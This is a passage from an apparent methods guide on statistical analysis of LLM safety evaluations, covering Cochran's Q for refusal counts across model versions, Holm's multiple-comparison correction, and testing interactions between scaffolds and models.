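Weidener and colleagues used Cochran's Q to compare three versions of Claude Opus (4.5, 4.6 and 4.7) on the same prompts. They counted each of a prompt's five runs as a separate case, which gave 703 cases and Q = 212.43. A better analysis would use each prompt once. By majority vote, versions 4.5 and 4.6 agreed on all 141 prompts, and version 4.7 refused 23 more and none fewer. For those 23 prompts, the three values of G are 0, 0 and 23, so

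Q = 2 × (3 × 23² − 23²) / (3 × 23 − 23) = 46

The p-value is about 10⁻¹⁰, so the conclusion still holds by a wide margin. If the change had been smaller, counting the repeats as separate cases could have produced a statistically significant result from very little evidence.

A significant Q shows only that at least one arm differs from the others. Researchers then compare the arms in pairs to find out which ones differ, and the number of tests grows quickly. If there are no real effects, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive.

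Holm's correction keeps that chance at or below 5%. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, until one fails. That result and all the later ones are then not significant. For example:

| Comparison | p-value | Holm's threshold | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call and MCP | 0.010 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| Direct call and function calling | 0.020 | 0.025 | Yes |
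| Function calling and MCP | 0.060 | 0.05 | No |

The simpler Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.05/m (0.0167 here) and would miss the second result. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and never finds fewer effects, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni.

Corrections make it harder to detect real effects. In Kotawala's other set of 40 model comparisons, a Bonferroni correction roughly doubled the number of questions needed per comparison and raised the number of gaps too small for the benchmark to detect from 11 to 14. Researchers should therefore name one or two main comparisons in advance and treat the rest as exploratory, or at least specify which tests the correction covers.

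### When effects go in opposite directions

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the map-reduce scaffold raised the average share of safe answers on the sycophancy benchmark by only 0.24 points, but individual models changed much more. On the same items, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8. Users of these two models would need opposite advice about this scaffold, and advice based on the average would be wrong for both.

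Chance can't plausibly explain the 35.6-point gap between the two effects. The benchmark has 500 items, so each effect has a standard error of at most about 4.5 points, even if every pair were discordant. In the worst case, the standard error of the gap would be 9 points, about a quarter of the gap itself. Gringras picked out the two models because they were so far apart, so the gap may be somewhat exaggerated, but not by enough to account for all of it.

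Other summaries can also make an architecture look unimportant when it helps some models and harms others. Gringras reports that the choice of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. The scaffold figure is small partly because gains in one model cancel losses in another, so the choice of scaffold may still matter for a particular model.

An interaction is an effect that depends on something else, such as the model or the attack type. Researchers often look for one by testing each model separately, but a significant effect in one model and a non-significant effect in another don't show that the two effects differ. Suppose refusals fall by 10 points in one model and 5 in another, each with a standard error of 4 points. The p-values are 0.012 and 0.21. Assuming the estimates are independent, the difference between the effects is 5 points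 with a standard error of 5.7, which gives p = 0.38.

The correct test is on the difference itself. If both models answered the same cases, researchers can calculate for each case

[Y(A) − Y(D)] for the first model − [Y(A) − Y(D)] for the second

and then use a cluster bootstrap to get an interval for the average. With more than two models, they can add terms to the regression that let each scaffold's effect vary by model and test all of them together. Gringras planned such a test with 15 terms for scaffold and model, and another with nine terms for scaffold and benchmark. Neither one directly tests the split between Opus and Llama 4, which involves a particular scaffold, model and benchmark at once.

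Whether an architecture's effect appears to differ between models can depend on the scale. If an architecture lowers refusals from 50% to 40% in one model and from 10% to 7% in another, the effects differ in percentage points (−10 and −3). But the odds of refusal fall by about a third in both, so a logistic regression would show almost no interaction between architecture and model. Percentage points are easier to interpret when making deployment decisions. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

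Interactions are also harder to detect than average effects. With two models and the same number of pairs for each, the difference between their effects has about twice the standard error of their average effect. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes about four times as many pairs as detecting the average effect itself.

A report should give the results for each combination of model and attack type before any average. Each result should include the number of prompts, the runs per prompt, both refusal rates, and the difference between them with its interval. If each prompt ran once per arm, the report should also give b and c. It should show the weights next to any average across attack types, because the mix of attacks can reverse the average's sign. If the interaction is large, the separate results should be the main finding, even if the researchers planned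 to report the average.
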